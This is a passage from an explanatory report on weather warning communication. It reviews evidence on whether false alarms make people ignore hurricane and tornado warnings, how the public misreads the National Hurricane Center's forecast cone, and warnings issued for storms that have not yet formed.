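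Dow and Cutter also asked what people would do next time. About a third said they would leave, 21 percent said they would not, and 48 percent said it would depend. Only a few of those who said they would not leave cited earlier false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, or at least safer than anywhere else, and 81 percent had stayed for both storms.

Trust in officials was low. Between 6 and 8 percent of people named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18 percent for the Weather Channel. Fewer than 2 percent said an official order would decide whether they evacuated in future. Dow interpreted this as a significant loss of credibility for officials, but all the interviews took place after both evacuations, so they can't show how much people had trusted officials before.

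### Tornado warnings and deaths

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from tornadoes, where about three in four warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false alarm ratio in the area each tornado struck. They accounted for other influences, including the tornado's strength and how much warning people had.

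Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher.

The study uses real casualties, so it doesn't depend on what people say they would do. But it doesn't measure whether people ignored warnings, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the model doesn't account for. The false alarm count can also mislead, because a warning is recorded as a false alarm if nobody can confirm a tornado. That may happen more often in thinly populated areas, where help may also take longer to reach the injured.

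### Counted and perceived false alarms

Two surveys suggest that people have little idea how common false alarms are, though they should have some idea if false alarms work by eroding trust. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people in counties that had tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, and found no link between a county's actual false alarm ratio and the ratio its residents perceived. Yet people in counties with higher actual ratios were less likely to take protective action.

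*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) repeated the comparison with 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. Perceived and actual false-alarm ratios were again unrelated, and residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. This time the actual ratio did not predict protective action. Somewhat surprisingly, people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

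Cause and effect may be reversed in that last result. People who take every warning seriously have more chances to notice that nothing happened, while someone who sleeps through the siren won't remember a false alarm.

Lim and colleagues found no effect of actual false-alarm ratios, but this is also weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The average county ratio was about 87 percent, and roughly 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been a false alarm. Many of those counties may have had few warnings. If each warning has a 75 percent chance of being false, a county with four warnings has a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of all four being false. Much of the difference between counties could therefore be luck, which would make a real effect hard to detect.

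Other surveys had different results from Lim and colleagues' on perceptions. In their review of earlier work, Lim and colleagues report that Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future warnings. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. Issuing fewer warnings would replace some false alarms with missed tornadoes, which could also damage trust.

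### An experiment with icy roads

An experiment can change the false alarm rate and keep everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer aid gave them advice, with more false alarms for some groups than others.

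*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (InsuranceNewsNet, 2015) describes a study of 354 participants in which very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, though the effect was moderate. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, improving both compliance and the quality of decisions.

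Such advice is hard to trust because even good advice under the cost-loss rule can consist mostly of false alarms. If the chance of freezing averages 30 percent on the nights when the aid recommends salt, 70 percent of its recommendations will be false alarms. Users who see only "salt the roads" may conclude that the aid is broken. If the aid also shows the chance of freezing, they can know to expect frequent false alarms.

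The players learned from a long series of forecasts, each with a quick result and only imaginary money at stake. A coastal household may go years between hurricane warnings, so it has far fewer chances to learn to trust or distrust them.

### Why the findings differ

A tornado warning gives people only minutes to act. They have little time to check whether the threat is real, so whether they act may depend on how much they trust the warning. With a hurricane, they have two days to follow the forecast, talk to neighbours and check the roads. Dow found that most people decided this way, weighing the storm's strength and path against the safety of their homes. Someone who no longer trusts the governor can still decide to leave after watching the Weather Channel.

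One needless hurricane evacuation, however, could discourage people more than several needless trips to the basement during tornado warnings, because it takes more time and money. Sheltering from a tornado usually wastes less than an hour if nothing happens, while a family that evacuates may lose several days and more than a thousand dollars. People's responses to Bertha and Fran show little sign of this effect, but both storms threatened the state in the same year, and Fran was more frightening.

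The studies also measure different things. Ripberger and colleagues asked about intentions, Dow and Cutter asked what people had just done, and Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries. Intentions are the weakest guide to behavior. Almost half of the people in South Carolina couldn't say what they would do in the next hurricane without knowing more about it, so a survey that makes them choose may record how they feel about the last one.

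The hardest result to explain is that of Trainor and colleagues, who found that people's behaviour was linked to the actual false alarm ratio even though they couldn't estimate it. People may have learned to relax without keeping count. Or local broadcasters and officials may sound less urgent after many false alarms, and residents may respond to their tone. The link may also be a coincidence of where people live, which is more plausible because the larger survey by Lim and colleagues didn't find one.

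### How large the effect would have to be

Even if a cry-wolf effect exists, issuing fewer alerts helps only if the gain in compliance outweighs the extra misses. Suppose ten hurricanes hit a town. A cautious forecaster warns of all ten but also issues many false alarms, and 60 percent of residents leave before each hurricane. A stricter forecaster issues far fewer false alarms but misses two hurricanes, and nobody leaves without a warning. To get as many people out in total, the stricter forecaster needs 75 percent to leave before each of the other eight (0.75 × 8 = 0.60 × 10).

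So to make up for missing one storm in five, having fewer false alarms would have to raise evacuation by 15 percentage points. In South Carolina, only about 3 percent of people left for Bertha and then stayed home for Fran, and false alarms may not explain all of those cases. Repeated false alarms could keep more people at home, but nothing in the hurricane evidence suggests an effect as large as 15 points.

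For tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by giving up lead time to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

Forecasters have since begun to issue fewer tornado alerts. Lim and colleagues note that false alarm ratios have fallen since 2012, but so have lead times and the share of tornadoes that had a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* attributes this to a higher threshold for warning, with no change in forecasting skill. Simmons told the paper that reducing false alarms had merit. By the 2009 estimates, however, the shorter notice would cancel most of the benefit.

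### Near misses and alerts that seem baseless

The official definition of a false alarm doesn't match the public's. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, some people said a tornado that formed but changed direction was a near miss rather than a false alarm. Others thought a false alarm meant a siren going off by accident. In a study by Donner and colleagues (2012), southerners counted even a watch as a false alarm if no tornado clearly appeared.

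Hurricanes usually leave visible evidence. After Bertha and Fran, South Carolina residents could see on television that the storms had devastated places further up the coast, and their own state had some wind damage. An alert looks more baseless when the storm weakens at sea or never forms, because no town is damaged.

Even a near miss that people understand doesn't always make them more careful. Dillon-Merrill argues in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* that whether people evacuate or prepare next time depends on the kind of near miss. If a falling tree just misses a house, its owners may decide that they were lucky, but if the storm leaves the house untouched, they may decide that the house is strong, even though the wind never reached the forecast speed.

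With hurricanes, the confidence people gain from staying safely may be a more serious danger than distrust of forecasts. People who stay when evacuation proves unnecessary save time and money, and they seem to have been right. In South Carolina, most of those who said they would never leave had stayed through two storms. They talked about the safety of their homes far more than about unreliable forecasts, though neither storm had hit those homes directly.

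### Explaining a cancelled alert and giving probabilities

None of these studies compared people who received an explanation for a false alarm with people who didn't. There is still an indirect case for explaining a cancelled alert, because people judge an alert by the reason it failed and many look for that reason themselves.

A useful explanation of a false alarm would address both the complaint that the forecast was wrong and the belief that a house has proved it can survive a hurricane. Suppose Port Ansel was 50 miles from the forecast track when its warning came out, with a 26 percent chance of hurricane-force winds, and the storm came ashore well down the coast. The county could tell residents that about three in four such warnings pass without hurricane-force winds in the town, so one miss doesn't mean the forecast was wrong. It could add that the highest wind in town was 45 mph, which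 doesn't show that their roofs can survive a hurricane.

Giving people probabilities has better support, because LeClerc and Joslyn tested it directly. Stating the chance beforehand is also more convincing than explaining it afterwards, when it can sound like an excuse. The experiment doesn't settle how people would react to the low probabilities common in hurricane warnings. A resident at the edge of a warned area who hears "10 percent" may decide to stay, even if the surge there would be deadly.

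NHC puts its wind speed probabilities in a separate table, but a local warning could give the probability along with what to do and why. It could read, "The chance of hurricane-force winds is one in ten. The water could kill anyone who stays in zone A, so people there should leave by Thursday evening."

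## The forecast cone and how it is misread

Many people judge their danger from a map before they read any watch or warning. The map they see most often is the forecast cone, which starts at the storm and widens along its forecast track. The cone shows where the storm's centre will probably go, but many people mistake it for the area the storm will damage. Henson (2026) reports in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* that the cone accounted for more than 70 percent of page views on the National Hurricane Center's website as Hurricane Irma approached Miami in 2017.

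### How NHC draws the cone

To draw the cone, NHC starts with the forecast positions of the storm's centre at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. It draws a circle around each position, and the cone is the outline around all the circles. Each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of NHC's track errors at that lead time over the previous five years. If NHC had made 300 forecasts for 48 hours ahead in those years, the radius of the 48-hour circle would be the 200th-smallest error.

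The 2026 circles use errors from 2021 to 2025. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* gives these radii:

| Hours ahead | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic (nautical miles) | 25 | 39 | 49 | 62 | 77 | 95 | 134 | 200 |
| Eastern and central Pacific (nautical miles) | 25 | 37 | 48 | 56 | 66 | 78 | 106 | 138 |

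These figures are radii, so the cone is twice as wide. In the Atlantic it is 124 nautical miles across at 48 hours and 400 at five days. News reports can mistake the radius for the width. WLRN's *See the changes in store for the 2026 hurricane season* (2026) gives the width as about 39 nautical miles at 24 hours and roughly 200 at five days, which is half the true width.

When NHC introduced the cone in 2002, it set each radius to the average error of the previous ten years, then switched to the two-thirds rule in 2007. The cone narrows as forecasts improve, and the Atlantic circles for 36 hours and beyond are 5 to 8 percent smaller than in 2025, according to NHC.

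NHC uses the same circles for every storm in a season, so the cone is no wider for a storm that is unusually hard to forecast. Its shape still varies with the storm's speed. A storm moving at 10 knots covers 1,200 nautical miles in five days, which makes the cone long and slender. At 4 knots it covers only 480, and the cone looks short and fat because its last circle is still 400 miles across. People may think the slower storm's track is less certain, although the circles are identical. NHC's wind speed probabilities reflect the uncertainty of a particular storm better, since they spread out more when the track models disagree.

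### Why two-thirds doesn't apply to the whole track

At any one of the eight forecast times, the storm's centre has about a two-thirds chance of being inside the circle for that time. The chance that it will be inside the corresponding circle at all eight times is lower, because a storm that is inside at 48 hours may be outside at 72.

If the errors at different times were independent, a storm's chance of being inside all eight circles would be (2/3)⁸, or about 4 percent. But a storm that is too far right at 36 hours is usually still too far right at 48. If errors follow a bell curve, the correlation DeMaria and colleagues found between those two errors implies that a storm inside its 36-hour circle has about a 90 percent chance of being inside its 48-hour circle. If the chance were 90 percent at each of the seven steps, about 32 percent of storms (2/3 × 0.9⁷) would be inside every circle.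 This rough estimate is about eight times the one that assumes independence.

Most people who look at the map care less about timing than about whether the storm's centre will stay within the outline. The National Hurricane Center, in its 2024 definition of the cone, put the chance of that at roughly 60 to 70 percent over five days. The figure is higher than 32 percent because most timing errors don't count against it. A storm that follows the forecast path at half the expected speed will be outside the later circles at the times they represent, but it will stay inside the cone.

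### What the cone leaves out

The cone describes only the centre of the storm, and dangerous weather can extend far beyond it. Suppose a storm's tropical-storm-force winds reach 120 nautical miles from its centre, as they did ahead of the storm that hit Port Ansel. If the centre passes along the edge of the 48-hour circle, those winds can reach 182 nautical miles from the forecast track, almost three times as far as the edge of the cone.

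The cone also doesn't show storm surge or rain. Some of the worst damage can come days later and far inland, as with Hurricane Helene in 2024, when flooding killed more than 100 people in and around western North Carolina. A town inside the cone may escape damage because the storm is small or passes on the other side of the cone.

### The centre line and Hurricane Charley

The first cone maps had a thin black line through the middle that marked the forecast track. It became controversial after Hurricane Charley struck Florida in August 2004. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, describe how the forecasts and alerts developed:

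| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, 11 p.m. | Most of Florida's west coast is under a hurricane watch |
| Thursday, 5 a.m. | The line passes over Tampa Bay, where it stays through Friday at 11 a.m. |
| Thursday, 5 p.m. | Hurricane warnings extend from the lower Florida Keys to north of Tampa Bay |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | NHC moves the line to Charlotte County, about 100 miles south of Tampa |
| Friday, 3:45 p.m. | Charley hits Punta Gorda, in Charlotte County, with 145 mph winds |

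People in Punta Gorda who acted on the warning had almost 23 hours to prepare, while those who waited until the forecast track pointed at them had less than two. Max Mayfield, then the NHC's director, said nobody there should have been surprised, because the area had been in the cone for four days.

Many people were surprised anyway. NOAA's *Literature Review Summary Report* (2019), a review of research on the cone, describes National Weather Service interviews with about 100 people around Punta Gorda and Fort Myers. Over 90 percent said they had heard that Charley would hit Tampa and realised too late that it could affect them.

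Broad and colleagues also studied how newspapers and the public understood the map. They collected 101 articles about the cone from 14 Florida newspapers. Of these, 42 percent told readers not to focus on the line, and 13 percent argued for removing it. About a third tried to explain what the line meant, but most of these explanations were probably not very helpful. One called it "the forecaster's best prediction" of the track, which doesn't tell readers how far off the prediction could be.

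After the 2004 season, the National Weather Service asked the public to choose between the original map and two alternatives. Of 962 respondents, 540 preferred the original, 201 chose a version with coloured circles instead of a line, and 121 chose one with dots for the forecast positions but no line between them. One respondent complained of having "mentally connected the dots" anyway. Others thought the alternatives showed a larger cone, although all three were the same size. The respondents had chosen to comment on a hurricane map, so they probably understood it better than the average Floridian.

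NHC kept the line but began to offer a map without it in 2007, and made that version the default in 2009. The change may not have been an improvement. NOAA's review describes an experiment by Meyer and colleagues (2013) in which people followed an approaching hurricane in a simulated living room with television, radio, newspapers and advice from peers. Those whose maps included the line prepared more than those who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the forecast track. Wu and colleagues found that people thought a hit was about equally likely whether they saw the line, the cone or both.

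### The edge of the cone and Hurricane Ian

People also tend to treat the edge of the cone as the limit of the danger, which Henson says researchers call the "containment effect". The largest survey on this is by Evans, Broad and colleagues, in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty” Graphic*. In 2019 they showed a cone map to 2,847 Florida residents online and asked a series of true-or-false questions. These are the shares who gave the wrong answer:

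| Mistaken belief | Share |
|---|---|
| The map shows the forecast size of the storm | 44% |
| The map shows where damage will occur | 40% |
| The cone shows all possible paths of the centre | 48% |
| Areas outside the cone are not predicted to be damaged | 48% |
| The dotted part of the cone (days 4 and 5) shows the storm at its largest | 58% |
| The dotted part shows where there will be heavy rain | 46% |

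Only 18 percent answered all four questions about the cone correctly. Random guessing would give about 6 percent, so some people did understand it.

But guessing would produce 50 percent wrong answers to each question, so the 48 percent figures don't show that almost half of Floridians firmly believe the cone is a boundary. Many may not have known the answer. The question about damage outside the cone is also ambiguous, since the cone doesn't predict damage anywhere.

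When Evans and colleagues asked people in an online survey about the letters that mark a storm's strength on the map, 29 percent were most worried by the D for a tropical depression, and only 26 percent by the M for a major hurricane. Some respondents may have rushed, as they earned $1.05 for 55 questions. They were also younger and better educated than Floridians in general, though more education didn't help, and on some questions went with slightly worse scores. But the researchers' eight focus groups in Miami, with 54 people in all, also had trouble with the map, so the confusion isn't only a product of the online survey.

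Hurricane Ian showed in 2022 why this misreading is dangerous. Less than 36 hours before Ian came ashore near Fort Myers, the official track pointed to the Tampa Bay area. But the National Weather Service says Ian's landfall point was within the cone or on its edge in every forecast. The storm's surge reached far beyond the cone and caused major flooding as far south as Naples. Henson puts the death toll at no fewer than 161 and the damage at $112 billion.

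Ian approached the coast at a narrow angle, which made its landfall hard to predict because a modest error in the forecast track could move the landfall point a long way. If a storm heads straight for the shore, a 20-mile sideways error moves the landfall by 20 miles. At 30 degrees to the shore, the same error moves it by 40 miles, and at 15 degrees by 77. The distance is the sideways error divided by the sine of the angle.

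The cone contained Ian's centre, as NHC intended, but someone in Naples who saw the town outside the cone could easily have concluded it was safe.

### The widening cone as a growing storm

The cone widens because forecasts are less certain further ahead, but some people think it shows the storm growing. Ruginski and colleagues (2016) and Padilla and colleagues (2017) asked people without training in forecasting to judge how much damage a storm might do. Some saw the cone, while others saw displays with many possible tracks. Those who saw the cone were more likely to think the storm would become larger or stronger over time.

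NOAA's review attributes part of this misreading to the cone's border, the most prominent feature on the map. A solid outline usually marks the edge of an object, such as a lake or a county, so readers can easily mistake the cone for the outline of a storm.

People who mistake the cone's width for the storm's size may expect a huge storm at the wide end, five days out, when the forecast is for a weak one. Near the narrow end, they may expect a small storm even though it could be large enough to bring dangerous winds well outside the cone.

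### How far the cone was to blame

Broad and colleagues cite a government survey that suggests the forecast track affected evacuation before Charley. In the areas most exposed to storm surge, 53 percent of people around Tampa Bay evacuated, compared with 31 percent in southwest Florida, where Charley came ashore. Both areas were under a hurricane warning, but the forecast track pointed only at Tampa. Broad and colleagues don't claim that the cone caused people to stay in Charley's path, because evacuation also depends on official orders, transport, past experience and other factors.

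About half of those who stayed in southwest Florida said they would have left if Charley had appeared to be heading directly for them. That is probably an overestimate, perhaps because it is easier to say afterwards that you would have left. If half of those who stayed in the most exposed areas had left, about 65 percent of people there would have evacuated, compared with 53 percent around Tampa Bay, where the forecast did point to a direct hit.

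The map was also only partly responsible for people's focus on Tampa. The residents interviewed after Charley had *heard* that the storm would hit Tampa, and any forecast of the most likely landfall can give that impression. Bryan Norcross, a television meteorologist in Miami, criticised stations on the west coast for urging viewers to watch the line. The National Weather Service's review of Hurricane Matthew (2016) found that the public and the agency's partners were still focusing on the line seven years after NHC removed it from its default map.

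The cone may not matter much to many people. In a study of mid-Atlantic residents by Saunders and Senkbeil (2017), 61 percent said they never or only occasionally used hurricane graphics to decide whether to evacuate. Most said they would stay in all eight scenarios they saw. But after Hurricane Charley, 57 to 68 percent of Floridians in each area said the forecast graphic had been very important in their decision. Floridians see the cone more often, and they had just lived through a hurricane.

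Charley provides a fairly strong case against the track line but a weaker one against the cone, because anyone in Punta Gorda who had believed the whole cone was in danger would have had good reason to leave. In Ian, by contrast, even someone who understood the cone perfectly could not have used it to predict the flooding in Naples.

### Other ways to show the uncertainty

One possible improvement is to soften the cone's edge. In *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation*, Millet, Majumdar and colleagues tested this on 43 university students in Miami. They compared NHC's cone with one that had a blurred edge and one that had three shades of grey, darkest near the forecast track. The new versions also had clearer legends and instructions.

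Each student saw nine storms in all three designs. For each map, the student divided 100 points among eight compass directions to show where the centre was likely to go. The researchers then compared the answers with those of three experienced meteorologists and added up the differences:

| Design | Average disagreement with the experts (0 is perfect, 200 is the maximum) |
|---|---|
| NHC's cone | 41 |
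| Three shades of grey | 43 |
| Blurred edge | 46 |

A score of 41 means the student put about 20 of the 100 points in the wrong directions. Neither redesign beat the original. The blurred cone was slightly but significantly worse, perhaps because its shading was too faint. Some students thought a fuzzy edge meant a less urgent warning.

The students may have done best with NHC's cone because they were used to it, as four-fifths had lived in places that hurricanes threatened. The task also tested only where people thought the centre would go, not whether someone just outside the cone would feel safe, which was the main concern behind blurring the edge. Eighteen students preferred NHC's cone for its design, and the five of them who explained what it meant all got it wrong.

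Forecasters can also replace the cone with many possible tracks, often called an ensemble display. In a study by Cox and colleagues (2013), 23 of 24 participants preferred an ensemble display to the cone. They learned more from it about how uncertain the path was, but Millet and colleagues note that participants found it harder to interpret overall. In Ruginski and colleagues' work, people who saw many tracks were also less likely to think the storm was growing.

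The main fault of these displays is that people react too strongly when a line crosses their town, as Padilla and colleagues found. Whether a line crosses a particular town can be a matter of chance. A map may have room for only 30 of the 1,000 storms in NHC's wind probability model. If one of the 30 crosses Port Ansel and none crosses the next town, Port Ansel will look more dangerous even if both towns have the same risk. Adding lines reduces this problem but makes the map too crowded to read.

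Liu and colleagues (2017) tried animations in which possible tracks or storm symbols appeared and faded. Moving symbols did the most to stop people from confusing uncertainty with the storm's size, but many viewers mistakenly thought the animation showed time passing.

### The 2026 cone

This year NHC made smaller changes to its standard map, which now shows hurricane and tropical storm watches and warnings inland as well as along the coast. On a redrawn map for Hurricane Milton (2024), the hurricane warning extends almost all the way across Florida and includes Orlando. The old version coloured only the coastline, so people in Orlando could not see from it that they were under a warning.

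This may help people who misread the cone's edge, since a county outside the cone can now be coloured for a warning on the same map. The map still doesn't show storm surge alerts. Inland alerts sometimes take longer to compile, so NHC may first publish a map with only the coastal ones and replace it later, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026).

NHC has also dropped the dotted shading for days 4 and 5, which 58 percent of people in the Florida survey had misread. The whole cone now has the same plain shading. This removes one source of confusion, but people can no longer see at a glance where the less certain part of the forecast begins.

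### The experimental cone

Alongside the standard map, NHC is testing a cone that should contain the storm's centre 90 percent of the time at each forecast hour. It uses ellipses instead of circles because timing errors (how far the storm is ahead of or behind the forecast) and sideways errors often differ in size. Berg told Henson that timing accounts for most of the error at four or five days, so raising the share to 90 percent makes the cone longer but not much wider.

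Suppose that at five days, timing errors are typically twice as large as sideways errors, and that both follow a bell curve. These are the shapes NHC would need if a circle with a radius of 200 nautical miles held two-thirds of the errors:

| Shape | Share of errors inside | Reach to each side (nautical miles) | Reach ahead and behind (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard circle | 67% | 200 | 200 |
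| Larger circle | 90% | about 310 | about 310 |
| Ellipse | 90% | about 190 | about 380 |

A larger circle would put many more towns inside the cone, while the ellipse leaves the cone's width almost unchanged. The ellipse helps less at shorter ranges if the two kinds of error are closer in size there. If they were equal at 48 hours, the ellipse would be a circle, and its radius would have to grow from 62 miles to about 90.

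The National Hurricane Center (NHC) says it bases the axes of each ellipse on the 90th percentile of the timing errors and of the sideways errors. If it used those two distances directly, the ellipse would hold only about 74 percent of the errors in this example, because a storm can fall outside it when the forecast is moderately wrong in both directions at once. For the ellipse to hold 90 percent, both axes would have to be about 30 percent longer. NHC presumably makes some adjustment, but it doesn't explain what it is.

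The storm's centre would leave a 90 percent cone less often. People would still think they are safe outside the cone, and they might become more confident of this because they would see fewer exceptions. A storm like Ian could still flood towns well beyond the edge. The longer cone might also look even more like a growing storm.

A larger cone also has a drawback, because more people would be inside it year after year without being hit, and some might stop paying attention. But the cone isn't an evacuation order. Gina Eosco, who directs NOAA's Weather Program Office, told Henson that the public sees it as an area of concern where people should keep following the forecast. For that purpose, a false alarm takes little more than the time needed to check the next update.

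The cone may change again. ABC13's *National Hurricane Center updates forecast products ahead of 2026 season* reports that NHC eventually wants a cone that adapts better to each storm. This could address the current use of the same circles for every storm.

Berg says that the experimental version has been well received at hurricane conferences, but the people who attend them are among the least likely to misread the cone. The public can comment through an online survey until November 30, 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-22* (2026). As in 2004, the responses will come from people interested enough to volunteer. A better test would show each version to a separate group of coastal residents, with their homes placed just outside the cone's edge, and ask what they would do.

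## Warnings for storms that have not yet formed

Before 2017, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) could not issue a watch, a warning or a forecast cone for a storm that had not yet formed. If a storm formed close to land, people on the nearest coast might get half a day's notice instead of a day and a half, even when forecasters had seen the danger coming. The NHC can now warn of a storm before it forms, and since 2025 it can publish a full forecast up to 72 hours before strong winds or storm surge reach land.

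### The old rule

A patch of stormy weather becomes a tropical cyclone only when it has organised thunderstorms and winds that circle a well-defined centre. *Changing Criteria for Issuing Tropical Cyclone Watches and Warnings* (Allen, 2017) describes a longstanding policy that barred the National Weather Service from issuing a tropical storm or hurricane watch or warning before a cyclone had formed.

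NHC's Tropical Weather Outlook gave the chance that a storm would form, and anyone could look up the tracks that computer models predicted. But Brown points out in *Potential Tropical Cyclone Advisories* that NHC published no track forecast of its own.

Three storms that formed near land show how little notice the policy could leave:

| Storm | Place | First warning |
|---|---|---|
| Humberto, 2007 | Texas | About 16 hours before landfall |
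| Tomas, 2010 | Barbados | About 11 hours before the storm struck |
| Bill, 2015 | Texas | At most about 12 hours before tropical-storm-force winds reached the coast |

Bill is the clearest case. On the morning of June 15, 2015, a reconnaissance aircraft over the Gulf of Mexico found signs of surface winds of 46 to 52 mph, according to Berg (2015), in *Tropical Cyclone Report Tropical Storm Bill*. Those winds were well above tropical-storm force, but NHC could not issue a warning because the disturbance had no well-defined centre. The centre formed at about 7 p.m., and NHC issued the warning at 10 p.m. Bill came ashore at 11:45 the next morning.

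NHC's outlook had mentioned possible tropical storm conditions on the Texas and Louisiana coasts about 36 hours before they arrived. This was effectively a tropical storm watch. If NHC had been free to issue a warning at 10 a.m., soon after the aircraft's measurements, Texas would have had twelve more hours' notice. The delay probably did little harm, since Bill caused no major wind damage and its two direct deaths were from flooding in Oklahoma.

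Tomas was more dangerous. Barbados had its first warning at about 3 p.m. on October 29, 2010, and an official advisory two hours later, according to the newspaper Nation News. Residents rushed to supermarkets and petrol stations. The regional disaster agency CDEMA (2010) reported that Tomas struck at about 2 a.m. on October 30 with winds near 70 mph. Islands further west had longer to prepare. According to the University of the West Indies, the eye reached St Vincent at about 4 p.m. that day, 23 hours after the Barbados advisory.

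*Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Tomas* (Pasch and Kimberlain, 2011) lists eight deaths in the Windward Islands and 35 in Haiti. Haiti had several more days to prepare than the Windward Islands did, so the late first alert did not contribute to most of these deaths.

Humberto is weaker evidence against the old policy. *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Humberto* (Blake, 2007) describes a weak low off Texas that had lost almost all its thunderstorms by 10 p.m. on September 11. The thunderstorms returned overnight, a depression formed at about 4 a.m., and NHC issued a tropical storm warning at 10 a.m. Humberto then strengthened quickly and came ashore at 2 a.m. the next day with 92 mph winds, only about two hours after NHC issued a hurricane warning.

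Brown uses Humberto as an example of the policy's limits, but letting NHC warn earlier would have gained a few hours at most. NHC's outlooks had never explicitly mentioned that a depression might form, and no reliable model had predicted a hurricane.

### Why formation is a poor trigger

Whether a disturbance counts as a tropical cyclone depends on its structure, while people on the coast need to know about its winds. A town's chance of strong winds has two parts:

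chance of strong winds = (chance it forms × chance of strong winds if it does) + (chance it doesn't form × chance of strong winds if it doesn't)

Suppose two disturbances each have a 70 percent chance of becoming a tropical storm and, if they do, a 50 percent chance of bringing tropical-storm-force winds to the town. The first already has such winds, as Bill did, and would still have a 40 percent chance of bringing them to the town if no centre formed. The second has only light winds and is harmless unless it develops.

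| | Chance of strong winds before it forms | Chance after it forms |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance that already has strong winds | 47% | 50% |
| Disturbance with light winds | 35% | 50% |

The town's risk hardly changes when the first disturbance forms a centre, yet under the old policy NHC could go from no alert to a warning at that moment. Formation changes the risk more for the second disturbance, but the risk beforehand is already large enough to justify preparing.

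### The 2017 change

In May 2017 NHC gained the option to issue alerts for potential tropical cyclones. These are disturbances that are not yet tropical cyclones but threaten to bring tropical storm or hurricane conditions to land. At that time, the threat had to be within 48 hours. The watches and warnings have their usual meanings and lead times.

Forecasters do not require a minimum chance of formation before issuing a watch or warning for a storm that has not yet formed. Brown explains that they consider the likely effects on land and whether the coast needs a watch or warning. They also try to avoid switching between types of warning. If a town first had an ordinary wind warning and then a tropical storm warning for the same winds, residents might think the danger had changed.

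For each potential tropical cyclone, NHC publishes the same products as for a storm that has formed, including a five-day forecast of track and intensity, a cone and wind speed probabilities. The public advisory also gives the chance of formation. NHC's outlook map shades the area where a disturbance might become a storm, but NHC removes this shading for a potential tropical cyclone because people could confuse it with the cone, which shows where the centre might go.

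Potential tropical cyclones and tropical depressions share one list of numbers. If three systems have already had advisories in a season, the next disturbance to threaten land becomes Potential Tropical Cyclone Four, then Tropical Depression Four if it develops into a depression. A disturbance that never develops still uses up its number.

NHC stops the advisories when it lifts the watches and warnings, or when the threat to land from wind and surge has faded enough. It can continue them briefly if it expects to need new alerts soon, for example within 6 to 12 hours. Brown warns that this can leave gaps. A disturbance might cross one group of islands, drop out of the advisories, and return to them days later as it approaches another coast. Once a disturbance becomes a tropical cyclone, the normal rules for ending advisories apply.

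Threats to shipping alone don't qualify. Allen gives no reason, but the change was meant to allow timely coastal watches and warnings, and ships already have separate forecasts. The National Hurricane Center says its marine branch issues more than 100 products a day. *Verification of Tropical Cyclone Genesis Forecasts*, by Brown, Molleda and Pasch, describes formal forecasts of storm formation that mariners had as early as 2001.

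### How reliable formation forecasts are

Over about two decades, the National Weather Service had several times discussed issuing warnings before a storm forms. According to Brown, the change was in NHC's ability to predict formation. On the day Hurricane Katrina formed in 2005, NHC wrote in its outlook only that a depression "could form later today or on Wednesday". In 2007 it began to map disturbances that might develop, and in 2008 it added probabilities. It extended the forecasts from two days to five in 2013, and to seven in 2023.

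These probabilities are useful only if storms form about as often as NHC predicts. At the time of the 2017 change, disturbances that NHC gave a 40 percent chance of forming within 48 hours did so about 43 percent of the time. The five-day forecasts were also accurate for predicted chances up to 40 percent, but disturbances given a 50 to 70 percent chance formed more often than predicted.

Later results are similar, though some years were worse. Cangialosi reported in a presentation that the two-day forecasts for 2018 were generally too low and less reliable than those for 2017. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) found that the 2024 two-day forecasts were too low for disturbances with a high chance of forming. For 2025, Cangialosi and colleagues found the two-day forecasts generally accurate, but slightly too low between 70 and 90 percent.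 The seven-day forecasts were too low between 10 and 30 percent.

NHC has mostly erred by giving disturbances too low a chance of becoming storms. A disturbance given an 80 percent chance therefore probably fails to develop slightly less than one time in five.

Useful forecasts need accurate percentages, but they must also separate the disturbances that will develop from those that won't, and do so early. If a third of all disturbances became storms, a forecaster could give every one a 33 percent chance and be right on average without helping anyone. Thirty hours before Bill formed, NHC raised the two-day chance of formation above 60 percent, which would have allowed a much earlier warning.

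NHC also has to know roughly where a storm will form. In 2025 the areas it marked on its Atlantic maps contained the place of formation 81 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the time when it had rated the chance as high.

The 2025 figures are based on 664 Atlantic forecasts, but one season is a small test because many of those forecasts cover the same disturbances. NHC issues a new forecast every six hours, so a disturbance it follows for five days counts 20 times. If that were typical, the 664 forecasts would cover only about 33 disturbances.

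### The first cases

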